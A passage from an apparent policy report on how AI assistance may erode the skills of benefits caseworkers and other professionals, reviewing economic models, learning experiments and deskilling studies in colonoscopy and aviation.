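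In the model with γ = 1, if a fully skilled worker immediately starts delegating 26% and continues to do so, her output jumps by about 22%. It then declines as her skill fades, drops below its original level after roughly five years and settles about 6% below it. For a manager who will have moved to another post by then, the decision is still correct by his own standards. Caosun and Aral call it an augmentation trap when the worker ends up worse off over her lifetime than she would have been without AI. This can happen because the person choosing how much to delegate has a shorter time horizon than she does, or because the employer ignores what the skill is worth to her.

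Comparing staff with and without AI can make the decline harder to see. In Heydari's example, assisted performance falls from 90 to 85 while unaided performance falls from 80 to 70. The advantage of using AI grows from 10 points to 15, so a report on its benefits would show an improvement even though the office does worse work than before.

A weakness of the skill equation is its assumption that only unaided work builds skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) also includes learning from work done with AI, which is greatest when the AI works about half the time, because people learn both from its useful output and from managing without it when it fails. If that is right, officials may have learned a good deal from the unreliable assistants of 2024 and will learn less from better ones. In the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), more AI assistance always shifts the distribution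 of skill downwards, but long-run productivity falls only if the loss of skill outweighs what the AI adds.

### Fewer seniors, and work that changes

Catrinescu extends the equations from one worker to a firm with juniors and seniors and simulates it from late 2022 to 2050. At the start, half of the firm's work is codified, meaning that AI can help anyone do it, and juniors do this half. Seniors do the other half, which takes tacit knowledge. The AI supplier gradually codifies more of the work by learning from all its customers, but it can't learn the 40% that is specific to the firm, such as how its old computer systems work or why a decision was taken years ago. New rules and products also make some codified work uncodified again. Juniors become seniors only by practising uncodified work without AI.

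In the main scenario, the number of juniors falls by 19% by 2027. By 2035 the firm produces new seniors at 36% of the old rate. Nearly all of this drop comes from juniors delegating work to AI. If they did their work without it, the rate would be 98%. The firm's output doesn't suffer for years, because it starts with more seniors than it now needs, but it runs short of them in 2032. The shortage leaves 1.5% of the work undone in 2035 and 9% in 2050. For a team that began with ten seniors and about fourteen juniors, Catrinescu puts the loss in 2035 at €26,000 a year or more, against a saving of €367,000, mostly in wages.

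The more alarming figures concern capacity on work that AI does not cover. It falls by 41% by 2035 in the main scenario, and by 79% by 2050 in the harshest one, which combines stronger models with AI agents. Catrinescu calculates this capacity by multiplying the number of seniors by the share of work that AI leaves uncovered, so it falls whenever AI covers more work, even if no senior leaves. In the main scenario the firm loses 32% of its seniors, and the rest of the fall occurs because AI covers more of the work. In the harshest scenario capacity falls mostly because the firm loses seniors, with fewer than three in ten remaining.

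Another of Catrinescu's scenarios shows that the measure can mislead. A firm that records its seniors' corrections and feeds them back into the AI loses 67% of this capacity by 2035, but it has all the seniors it needs and leaves no work undone. It also copes better with a shock. In 2040 Catrinescu makes a quarter of the firm's work revert from AI to people, as a new benefits law might. Twelve years later, the firm in the main scenario still leaves 16% of its work undone, while the firm that recorded corrections leaves 5%.

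Nobody has measured how fast suppliers codify tacit work, how much firms teach their AI, or what share of their work is firm-specific. Catrinescu acknowledges this and varies the assumptions. When the share of firm-specific work ranges from 10% to 80%, the loss of output in 2035 ranges from nothing to 7.6%, but the rate at which the firm produces seniors hardly changes. The low point for juniors in 2027 follows from the adoption speed Catrinescu assumed. If suppliers codify almost no tacit work, the firm employs fewer juniors and keeps its seniors, which would also fit the employment data so far. The simulation is better evidence for the order of events, in which a firm stops producing seniors years before its output falls, than for any of the dates.

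### Giving beginners the uncovered work

Catrinescu's remedy is to have juniors do some of the work that AI can't do, without help. In a benefits office, a second-year caseworker might decide whether a couple has really separated, while the AI handles the ordinary claims she would once have started with. This reverses the usual order of training, and its drawback is that beginners do hard work badly.

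When the simulated firm gives juniors a fifth of its uncovered work, it produces seniors at 59% of the old rate instead of 36%. This keeps the number of seniors within 2% of what the firm needs through 2050, but it lowers quality every year by the equivalent of about 4% of the firm's output. In 2035 the firm loses 4.1% of output, compared with 1.5% if it had done nothing, so a manager judged on the current year's output would not choose this policy. The firm benefits only later, with a loss of 4.7% in 2050 instead of 9.1%.

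The loss might be smaller in practice. Catrinescu points out that a tool could hold back its answer until the junior has attempted the case. The junior would get the practice, and the firm could still send out the better answer. The model can't represent this because it uses a single number for how much AI goes into both the junior's practice and the finished work. Holding back the answer would also help least on work specific to the firm, where the AI's answer is unreliable. The junior also has to find out what happened to her decision. If the office sends every overturned decision to the senior who signed it, only the senior learns from the mistake.

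An agency would have to choose which cases to use for training, since experienced people have little time. Heydari simulates a workflow with several specialised stages, in which human review is scarce and reviewers gain expertise by doing it. Assigning reviews according to how people's skills were developing worked better than the best fixed timetable, and a simple priority rule kept nearly all of the benefit. This suggests that a benefits office supervisor with a list of who still needs practice on which kind of case could do about as well as an elaborate system, although Heydari tested the rule only in a simulation.

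However, a benefits office can't treat lower quality as just a cost of production, because a claimant whose case goes to a trainee has the same right to a correct decision as anyone else. An experienced colleague would need to check the trainee's decision before it goes out, and Catrinescu's figures don't include the time this takes.

### Shared knowledge and paying for training

A caseworker who works out a self-employed plumber's income learns about that plumber and about irregular earnings in general, and she can pass the general knowledge on to colleagues. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a society in which good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case, and the same effort produces both. In the model, people take little account of the general knowledge they create for others. When AI agents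 give good advice on particular cases, people make less effort and stop renewing the stock of general knowledge.

Everyone may make better decisions at first. But if the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort readily enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. Some general knowledge survives if AI can generate new knowledge. More accurate advice makes a collapse more likely, although better sharing of what people learn makes it less likely. MIT's Stone Center, which published the paper, concludes that a society already below the tipping point would need a temporary moratorium on agentic AI and then a permanent cap on its accuracy. An agency that adopted the cap would knowingly decide some claims worse than it could. Sharing knowledge doesn't have this drawback, and an agency can do more of it by circulating notes on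 hard cases and on decisions that tribunals overturn.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who don't overlap with the next. She argues that including older people who pass on what they know would change the model's central results about stability. The objection is serious for a benefits office, where a recruit may share a room with someone who joined thirty years earlier. The calculation for the 1,000 officials includes overlapping careers, which delay the loss but don't prevent it. Unlike a society of separate individuals, an agency also has a reason to pay for its caseworkers' effort, because it benefits from the general knowledge they create for one another.

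Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, ask when it would still be profitable for an employer to take on a trainee. The trainee has no money and can't credibly promise to pay later, so she does menial work in exchange for knowledge, which the expert passes on gradually. AI makes the menial work less valuable but can make a trained expert more valuable. Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that "it's a race between the two" effects.

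In a revised version of Garicano and Rayo's paper, the outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI may end it.

A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. An unpaid trainee will stay only if what she could earn by leaving grows at the interest rate r. If training lasts T years and ends with output X, she must start with output Xe^(−rT). The present value of what the employer collects is Xe^(−rT) × T, which is greatest when T = 1/r, or ten years at an interest rate of 10%. The trainee then starts with 1/e of an expert's output. If AI can do work at that level for almost nothing, she has to start at a higher level, which leaves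 the employer less to teach her in exchange for work.

### When the employer is a state

A government agency doesn't need its trainees to be profitable. It pays them from a budget and can keep doing so after their menial work becomes worthless, if someone approves the money. Private firms have a harder time because a firm that pays to teach general skills may lose the trainee to a rival, a problem the economist Gary Becker identified. Firms deal with this by having juniors bring in money while they learn. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews, according to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by Rayo's co-author. If AI does those reviews, the firm loses the income that paid for the training.

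Becker's problem and Lovett's argument about expertise as a commons apply only weakly to a benefits agency, because it has few rivals to lose staff to or hire from. In year 20 of the opening example, the agency is short of 165 experienced officials. An accounting firm with that shortage could raise salaries and fill many of the posts within months, but the agency would have to train people itself.

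Much of what a caseworker knows is useful only in her own agency. In Catrinescu's simulation, the agency would probably fall near the upper end of the range for employer-specific work, where the loss of output in 2035 is 7.6% rather than 1.5%. Published laws and tribunal decisions make the work less employer-specific, because any supplier can train its AI on them. A government could record its officials' corrections and use them to improve its own system. In the simulation, this avoids the loss in 2035, but the firm still produces new senior staff at less than a third of the old rate.

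The firm in Catrinescu's model can leave some of its work undone, but a benefits agency must by law decide every claim, so a shortage of experienced staff would lead to a backlog or bad decisions. The agency also doesn't control when its work changes. Catrinescu treats the return of a quarter of the work to people as a single shock in 2040, whereas a parliament can rewrite the benefit rules after any election and may give the agency only a few months to prepare.

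Budgeting matters most for how far ahead a government plans. A finance ministry that approves spending year by year sees the cost of a trainee immediately, but the shortage that trainee would have prevented is ten or more years away. Catrinescu calculates the present value of the output lost in the harshest scenario, for the staff needed to cover one full set of the firm's tasks. The loss comes to less than €1,000 at the 33% discount rate of a manager who plans three years ahead, and €190,000 at the 2% rate Catrinescu uses for society as a whole. The saving in wages would also be worth more at the lower rate, so these figures don't show that the agency should refuse the AI. But governments commonly assess roads and flood defences at rates of a few percent, and a finance ministry could assess its trainee posts in the same way.

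## Experiments on learning and judgement with and without AI

How quickly an agency runs short of experienced officials depends partly on what its novices learn while they work with AI. Caosun and Aral assume that only unaided work builds skill, which experiments can test. Researchers give AI to a random part of a group, let everyone work for a while, then take the AI away and compare what people can do. They assign the AI at random because people who choose to rely on it may already be less skilled or less interested.

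### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers to learn Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program do several things at once. All used Python at least once a week, and none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*.

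The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code and narrowest on questions about reading it. Shen and Tamkin suggest this is likely because the engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. A caseworker learns in a similar way when a colleague hands back one of her decisions.

The AI group learned less, and using AI helped it little on the tasks. It was not significantly faster on average, though everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 engineers without AI did not. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

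More than half of the participants had been programming for seven years or longer, so they are more like experienced caseworkers learning a new benefit than new recruits. Participants without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so even experienced programmers learned less of the new material when they used AI.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

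| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

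The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The other twelve averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. The participants chose how to use AI, and those who asked about concepts may have been the ones who would have learned most anyway, so we can't conclude from these averages that AI does no harm to people who ask it to explain things.

### Answers and hints

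In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing which kind of help students got. In autumn 2023 they ran four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without notes or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their textbooks and notes, others had a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the rest had a tutoring version instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers had supplied the tutoring version with the correct solutions and common student mistakes.

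During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook classes, and those with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. In the exam, the textbook classes averaged 32 marks out of 100 and the plain-chatbot classes about 27, which is 17% lower. The tutoring classes did about as well as the textbook classes.

When Bastani and colleagues asked the plain chatbot for the answers, it was right only 51% of the time, so the students might have learned its mistakes. They could test this because each exam question had a similar practice question. If so, students should have done worst on exam questions whose practice versions the chatbot often got wrong. They found no clear sign of this for errors of reasoning, which were much more common than arithmetic errors. It is more likely that the students took answers from the chatbot instead of working them out. A current model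 would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but copying from it would be at least as easy.

The students with the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Shen and Tamkin's engineers judged their learning more accurately, since the group without AI reported learning more. Asking trainees how much they are learning is therefore useful, but their answers are not reliable.

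A much shorter exposure can produce a similar drop. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of about 15 minutes each with Americans recruited online. Some participants could use a GPT-5-based assistant for most of the problems, then lost it without warning for the last three.

In the first experiment, on fractions, the AI group solved 57% of those last problems and the comparison group solved 74%. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems. This removed weak participants from the comparison group but not those who had passed with the AI's help. The second experiment tested everyone's basic skill beforehand, and the gap was smaller, with 71% for the AI group and 77% for the comparison group. In the third, on reading comprehension,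 the scores were 76% and 89%.

The AI group also skipped more problems. In the reading experiment it skipped 8% and the other group skipped 1%, but in the second fractions experiment the difference was small enough to be chance. Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a loss of persistence. However, their participants lost no money by skipping, and a caseworker can't skip a claim, so this finding is harder to apply to a government office than the drop in correct answers.

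The second experiment also shows that comparing people by how they chose to use AI can be misleading. Of the AI group, 61% said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. Another 12% reported not using the AI at all, and they solved 89%. They had practised without help, as had the comparison group, which solved 77%. The 12-point difference can hardly be an effect of AI. It probably reflects the kind of person who turns down help, even though the short test at the start had found no significant difference between the groups. Differences between the people themselves could also explain the 11-point gap between those who took hints and those who took answers, and much of the contrast among the programmers.

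Unaided performance is also hard to measure. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the next pilot, despite a stricter warning. For the main study, Shen and Tamkin switched recruitment platforms and checked the screen recordings. An agency that wanted to know what its staff could do without AI would have to supervise the test.

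### Consultants who could do the work but not explain it

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton* reports an experiment from the spring of 2024 in which Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at the Boston Consulting Group two data science tasks, with up to 90 minutes for each. Most of the consultants had little training in data science. Half of them had GPT-4 and some training in using it, and the others learned to use Google and programmers' help sites. The researchers designed the tasks so that GPT-4 could guide people but would fail on its own. Of the 986 consultants who signed up, 487 completed both tasks.

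On the coding task, the consultants with GPT-4 came within 14 percentage points of the firm's own data scientists, while those without it were 63 points behind. GPT-4 improved scores by 20 points on the statistics task and 18 points on the prediction task. Everyone then answered five technical questions without AI, and the two groups did equally well.

Wiles and colleagues conclude that the consultants kept little or no knowledge once they lost the tool. Their test does not fully support this, because nobody had answered technical questions before the tasks, so equal scores could mean that both groups learned something or that neither did. The consultants who had used GPT-4 did no worse than their colleagues, unlike the Turkish students who had used the plain chatbot. But a manager who saw only the consultants' code would have badly overestimated what they knew. Yao makes the same point about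 judging ability from good documents.

The consultants had not learned where GPT-4 fails either. Before and after the tasks, the researchers asked them how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. Afterwards, on every problem GPT-4 could not solve, consultants who had used it rated its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than colleagues who had not. This is at least as worrying for oversight capacity as the five technical questions, because people who expect a system to be right have little reason to check it.

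### Caseworkers and wrong suggestions

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested that kind of checking with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers, who had about four years of experience on average, help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. They answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps, the American programme that helps poor households buy food. The researchers based the questions on errors that government staff make. Thirty-one caseworkers answered alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers set the number of wrong suggestions in advance, from none to 21.

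In a test on real rules, caseworkers who do this work every day got 49% right on their own. With suggestions they averaged 70%, and 76% when the suggestions were nearly all correct.

Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On easy questions that the chatbot sometimes got wrong, caseworkers working alone were right about 75% of the time. When the chatbot suggested a wrong answer to the same questions, caseworkers were right about 30% of the time. Since the researchers assigned the suggestions at random, many of these caseworkers must have given up an answer they would otherwise have chosen. Lovett argues that catching a plausible mistake requires knowledge of the subject. Here caseworkers apparently had the knowledge but deferred to the chatbot anyway, so training alone may not be enough to produce good checkers.

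The caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they agreed with good and poor chatbots about equally often. More experienced caseworkers did only slightly better.

But agreeing with the chatbot was usually sensible. A person who gets 49% right alone will do better by accepting everything from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. With the best chatbots, caseworkers who followed every suggestion would have scored at least 96%, about 20 points more than they did using their own judgement. This supports the objection that a second AI system might do the checking better. A human checker improves on such a system only if she knows enough about the cases it gets wrong to correct it, and few of these caseworkers did. Only 4% said they were very familiar with the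 material, because they have to cover a dozen or more programmes. The government staff who decide food-stamp claims have more training and cover fewer programmes, so they might catch more errors.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content under the European Union's Digital Services Act. It compared conventional explainable AI, which typically recommends an answer and gives reasons, with "evaluative" AI, which typically sets out evidence for and against the possible answers. When the AI was wrong, people using the evaluative version were 28 percentage points more likely to choose the right provision. A benefits agency could present a doubtful separation claim in the same way, although caseworkers would need time to read both sides.

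AI also helped reviewers in a study of court work. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued never responds, and someone has to check that the request meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88%, and cut their review time by more than 25%. They improved even though they already made far fewer mistakes than the caseworkers without AI.

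*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with officials who decide unemployment benefit claims in Colorado, though only eight took part. If a worker says she quit over safety and her employer disagrees, these adjudicators write follow-up questions to establish what happened. An AI tool suggested topics and drafted questions. The adjudicators used it in alternate weeks on old claims, and quality reviewers compared the drafts without knowing how they had been written.

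All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but it saved them an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance, and reviewers saw no clear improvement in quality. The exceptions were two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred their colleagues' unaided drafts to this pair's, but that preference disappeared when the pair had the tool.

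### AI as a tutor

Those two adjudicators are a small example of how AI might help a recruit. Adjudicators take years to learn to write good questions, and many build up a private bank of them in a spreadsheet. The researchers trained the drafting tool on questions from adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced, so a recruit could see roughly what an expert would ask on every claim. Without the tool, recruits in many offices rely on a senior colleague to read a few of their decisions when the colleague has time.

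The pair alternated between weeks with and without the tool, so many of their unaided weeks came after weeks with it. Reviewers still rated their unaided drafts well below their colleagues'. A few weeks of seeing better questions apparently did not close the gap, although two people are far too few to settle whether people learn from the tool.

There is better evidence that AI can teach when it is used for teaching. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no help. ChatGPT's hints produced learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for no help, and the gains were statistically indistinguishable from those produced by the human hints. People can therefore learn while being helped. But the tutors only wrote hints, whereas a good senior colleague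 also notices when a recruit keeps making the same mistake and decides which case to give him next.

The Turkish tutoring version was less successful. It greatly improved practice scores but did not improve exam scores. The two results are compatible, because the Turkish students without AI had textbooks, notes and a teacher's introduction to the topic, which are harder to improve on than no help. An AI tutor could add a lot in an office that leaves its recruits to work things out alone, but might add very little in one with good manuals and patient senior staff.

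A stronger model will not necessarily teach better. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools the results of earlier studies, found no significant difference between older and newer versions of ChatGPT, possibly because the students' tasks rarely needed more than the older versions could do. The design of the tutor may matter more. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes a mentoring programme for disadvantaged students in which the AI could discuss strategy but not supply answers. The programme helped the students regulate their own learning.

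A benefits agency would need experienced people to design such a tutor. Teachers gave the Turkish tutor its solutions and lists of common mistakes, and the Colorado tool learned from the best adjudicators. A current model could probably work out the published rules, but not why a given office asks for a second proof of address. The agency would have to build the tutor while it still employed people who knew the reasons for such practices.

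An agency would also have to get recruits to use an assistant that gives hints. Most of Liu and colleagues' participants asked for answers when they could have asked for hints. A recruit with thirty claims to finish by Friday has a stronger reason to do the same, especially if the ordinary assistant is open in the next window.

### From minutes to careers

The engineers had AI for at most 35 minutes, the consultants for three hours and the students for part of four school sessions. A caseworker works something like 1,700 hours in her first year. The losses might add up over that time, because she needs what she learned on ordinary claims to understand harder ones. They might also shrink if a few embarrassing mistakes teach her to ask for explanations. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they do not know whether the drop lasts even for hours.

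Longer trials have their own difficulties, such as participants using the AI too little to gain or lose much skill. Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot of a benefits chatbot in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. About two thirds of the caseworkers who had access used it. They sent an average of 14 questions each, about one a week, and use declined over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for experiments in which people use a system repeatedly. So far, the more striking evidence on months of use comes from observational studies, such as the one in which Polish doctors found fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after AI was introduced.

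These experiments also measured what individuals could do, so they provide almost no evidence about collective tacit knowledge. A recruit who asks an AI system about housing costs gets a good answer and doesn't ask the colleague who knows the subject. She may do well on a quiz about housing costs, but she hasn't met the colleague, and the colleague doesn't know that she has three odd claims from the same landlord. To detect that kind of loss, researchers would have to give AI to some offices and not to others, then compare how each office handled a case that no single person could solve.

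## Skill loss observed in pilots, doctors and caseworkers

A caseworker who has decided claims by hand for fifteen years has much more skill to lose than a student who practised for an afternoon, and she may lose it more slowly. To test this, researchers need to measure the unaided performance of people who were already skilled when automation arrived and then worked with it for months or years. Because researchers can't easily assign careers at random, they mostly compare the same professionals before and after automation arrived, or compare those who practise often with those who rarely do.

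### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

Four Polish centres installed such a system in November and December 2021 as part of a trial. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors had its help only on some days. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used the records to compare examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the installation with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first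 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

Before the installation, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%, and afterwards in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the 19 doctors improved. Each of the 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

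Other changes over the same winter could also explain the fall. The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. More of the later patients were also men, who have more adenomas than women. After the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether the patient was 60 or older, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But they could adjust only for what the records contained, and the reason for the examination was missing from the records of more than a third of patients.

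The number of examinations in the study also rose, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. Poland had suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed from the earlier ones in unrecorded ways, and the doctors may have hurried. The records don't include how long each doctor took to withdraw the camera, which would have helped show whether they hurried. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of examinations in the study.

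Some of the fall may be a return to normal after an unusually good autumn. The centre with the highest rate before AI, 39.7%, had the largest fall, about 12 percentage points. Centres that happen to be doing unusually well when a study begins tend to do worse later, with or without AI.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI in the first. Yet a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. Perhaps the doctors' skills had declined so much that the AI could not make up for it, or perhaps the patients of early 2022 had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first explanation and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors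 in those trials did worse than usual when it was off. The study did not include similar centres that had no AI during the same months, which would have shown whether detection fell there too.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have just searched less carefully. They had decades of experience and probably didn't forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the image when AI was marking growths, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected a computer to help. A doctor used to waiting for a marker might keep waiting when the system is off. She could presumably break that habit faster than she could relearn a lost skill.

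van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, interpreted the change as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and may put the effort into something else, such as inspecting the blind spots of the bowel. On this view, the change becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else, so this is still a guess. In their reply, three of the study's authors described it as hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. Catrinescu makes a further point about timing. A missed growth may come to light only at a later examination or as a cancer, so three months gave the doctors little chance to learn from their misses and become more careful again.

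### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics and found no such decline. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 examinations without AI, then 100 with it, then 100 after they stopped using it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp that looked at least 5 mm across. The Polish figures count adenomas of any size, so only the changes along each row of the table can be compared, not the rates themselves.

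| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, found more polyps while they had AI. They seem to have kept some of that gain afterwards, but most of what they kept disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. Three of the seven, who had found relatively few polyps from the start, did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase.

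For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The Polish estimate lies just outside that range and is very uncertain, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The studies also used different measures, which may explain some of the difference. If doctors missed more tiny growths, the Polish figure would fall but the Norwegian one would not. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed in Poland, which fits this explanation, although the doctors found few of them in either period.

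Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss of skill might therefore fade once people stop using AI. That would help an agency that had to switch its system off, provided it could get through the first weeks.

However, doctors at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023 did not get worse at finding adenomas without it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,712 examinations by 53 doctors there in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had already been good at finding adenomas continued to improve over the three years, and the others stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors can improve a lot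 in three years through ordinary practice, which could conceal a small loss caused by AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or from a design open to other explanations. That seems right, and the Norwegian and Japanese results weaken it. Experienced doctors may search less thoroughly on days without AI, but these studies give little reason to think that a few months of using it destroys their skill. The studies did not measure the effects of ten years of use.

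### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and researchers can test them safely in a simulator. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The researchers graded the flying and asked the pilots what they were thinking about.

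The pilots' hand skills were mostly intact. They scanned the instruments and controlled the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the mental work that automation normally does for them. Without a map display, some lost track of the aircraft's position. They also struggled to decide which navigation step came next and to recognize when an instrument had failed. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot must build and keep updating a picture of the situation, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

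Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, found a loss of manual flying skill. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots kept less precisely to the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school, so a long career did not make up for a lack of recent flying. But long-haul pilots also make fewer flights, and therefore fewer landings, each month, so automation is only part of the reason they are out of practice.

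The two studies can both be right. Casner and colleagues judged whether pilots flew acceptably, while Haslbeck and Hörmann measured how far a much larger group strayed from an exact path, which can reveal a smaller loss of skill. Pilots can usually still land when their hand skills have become less precise, but if they no longer know where the aircraft is, they may fly the wrong way even with good control. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) also cites research from the 1970s in which different flying skills faded at different rates and pilots generally retained their motor skills after a break.

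For *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen had thirty airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. Their performance was below the standard for the US airline transport licence. Gillen tested them only once, so the result can't show how much skill they had lost or whether automation was the cause.

Almost all of a caseworker's skill is mental. She keeps track of what a claimant has and hasn't shown, decides what to ask next, and notices when a figure can't be right. These tasks closely resemble the three that gave Casner's pilots trouble. The comparison is limited, because a caseworker can reread the file, while a pilot has to keep the situation in mind as the aircraft moves.

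Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was on also did worse at the mental tasks. Casner and colleagues conclude that keeping these skills may depend on how actively pilots supervise the automation. If the same is true of office work, a caseworker who works out her own answer before reading the AI's draft might keep her skills for years, while a colleague who only approves drafts would not. But the finding is a correlation among 16 pilots, and the attentive ones may have been more skilled to begin with.

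People also avoid practice if it can get them into trouble. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand on ordinary flights because they fear triggering an alert in the airline's monitoring system. An airline's rules requiring manual practice will achieve little if its monitoring makes pilots nervous about doing it. A benefits office could create the same problem by questioning every caseworker who departs from the AI's recommendation.

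### Overruling the computer in government

Field studies of officials who use software mostly record which decisions the officials still make and how often they overrule it. The studies seldom test what officials can do without it. The software studied also predates current AI and typically produces a calculation, a category or a score, without a written argument that might persuade the official.

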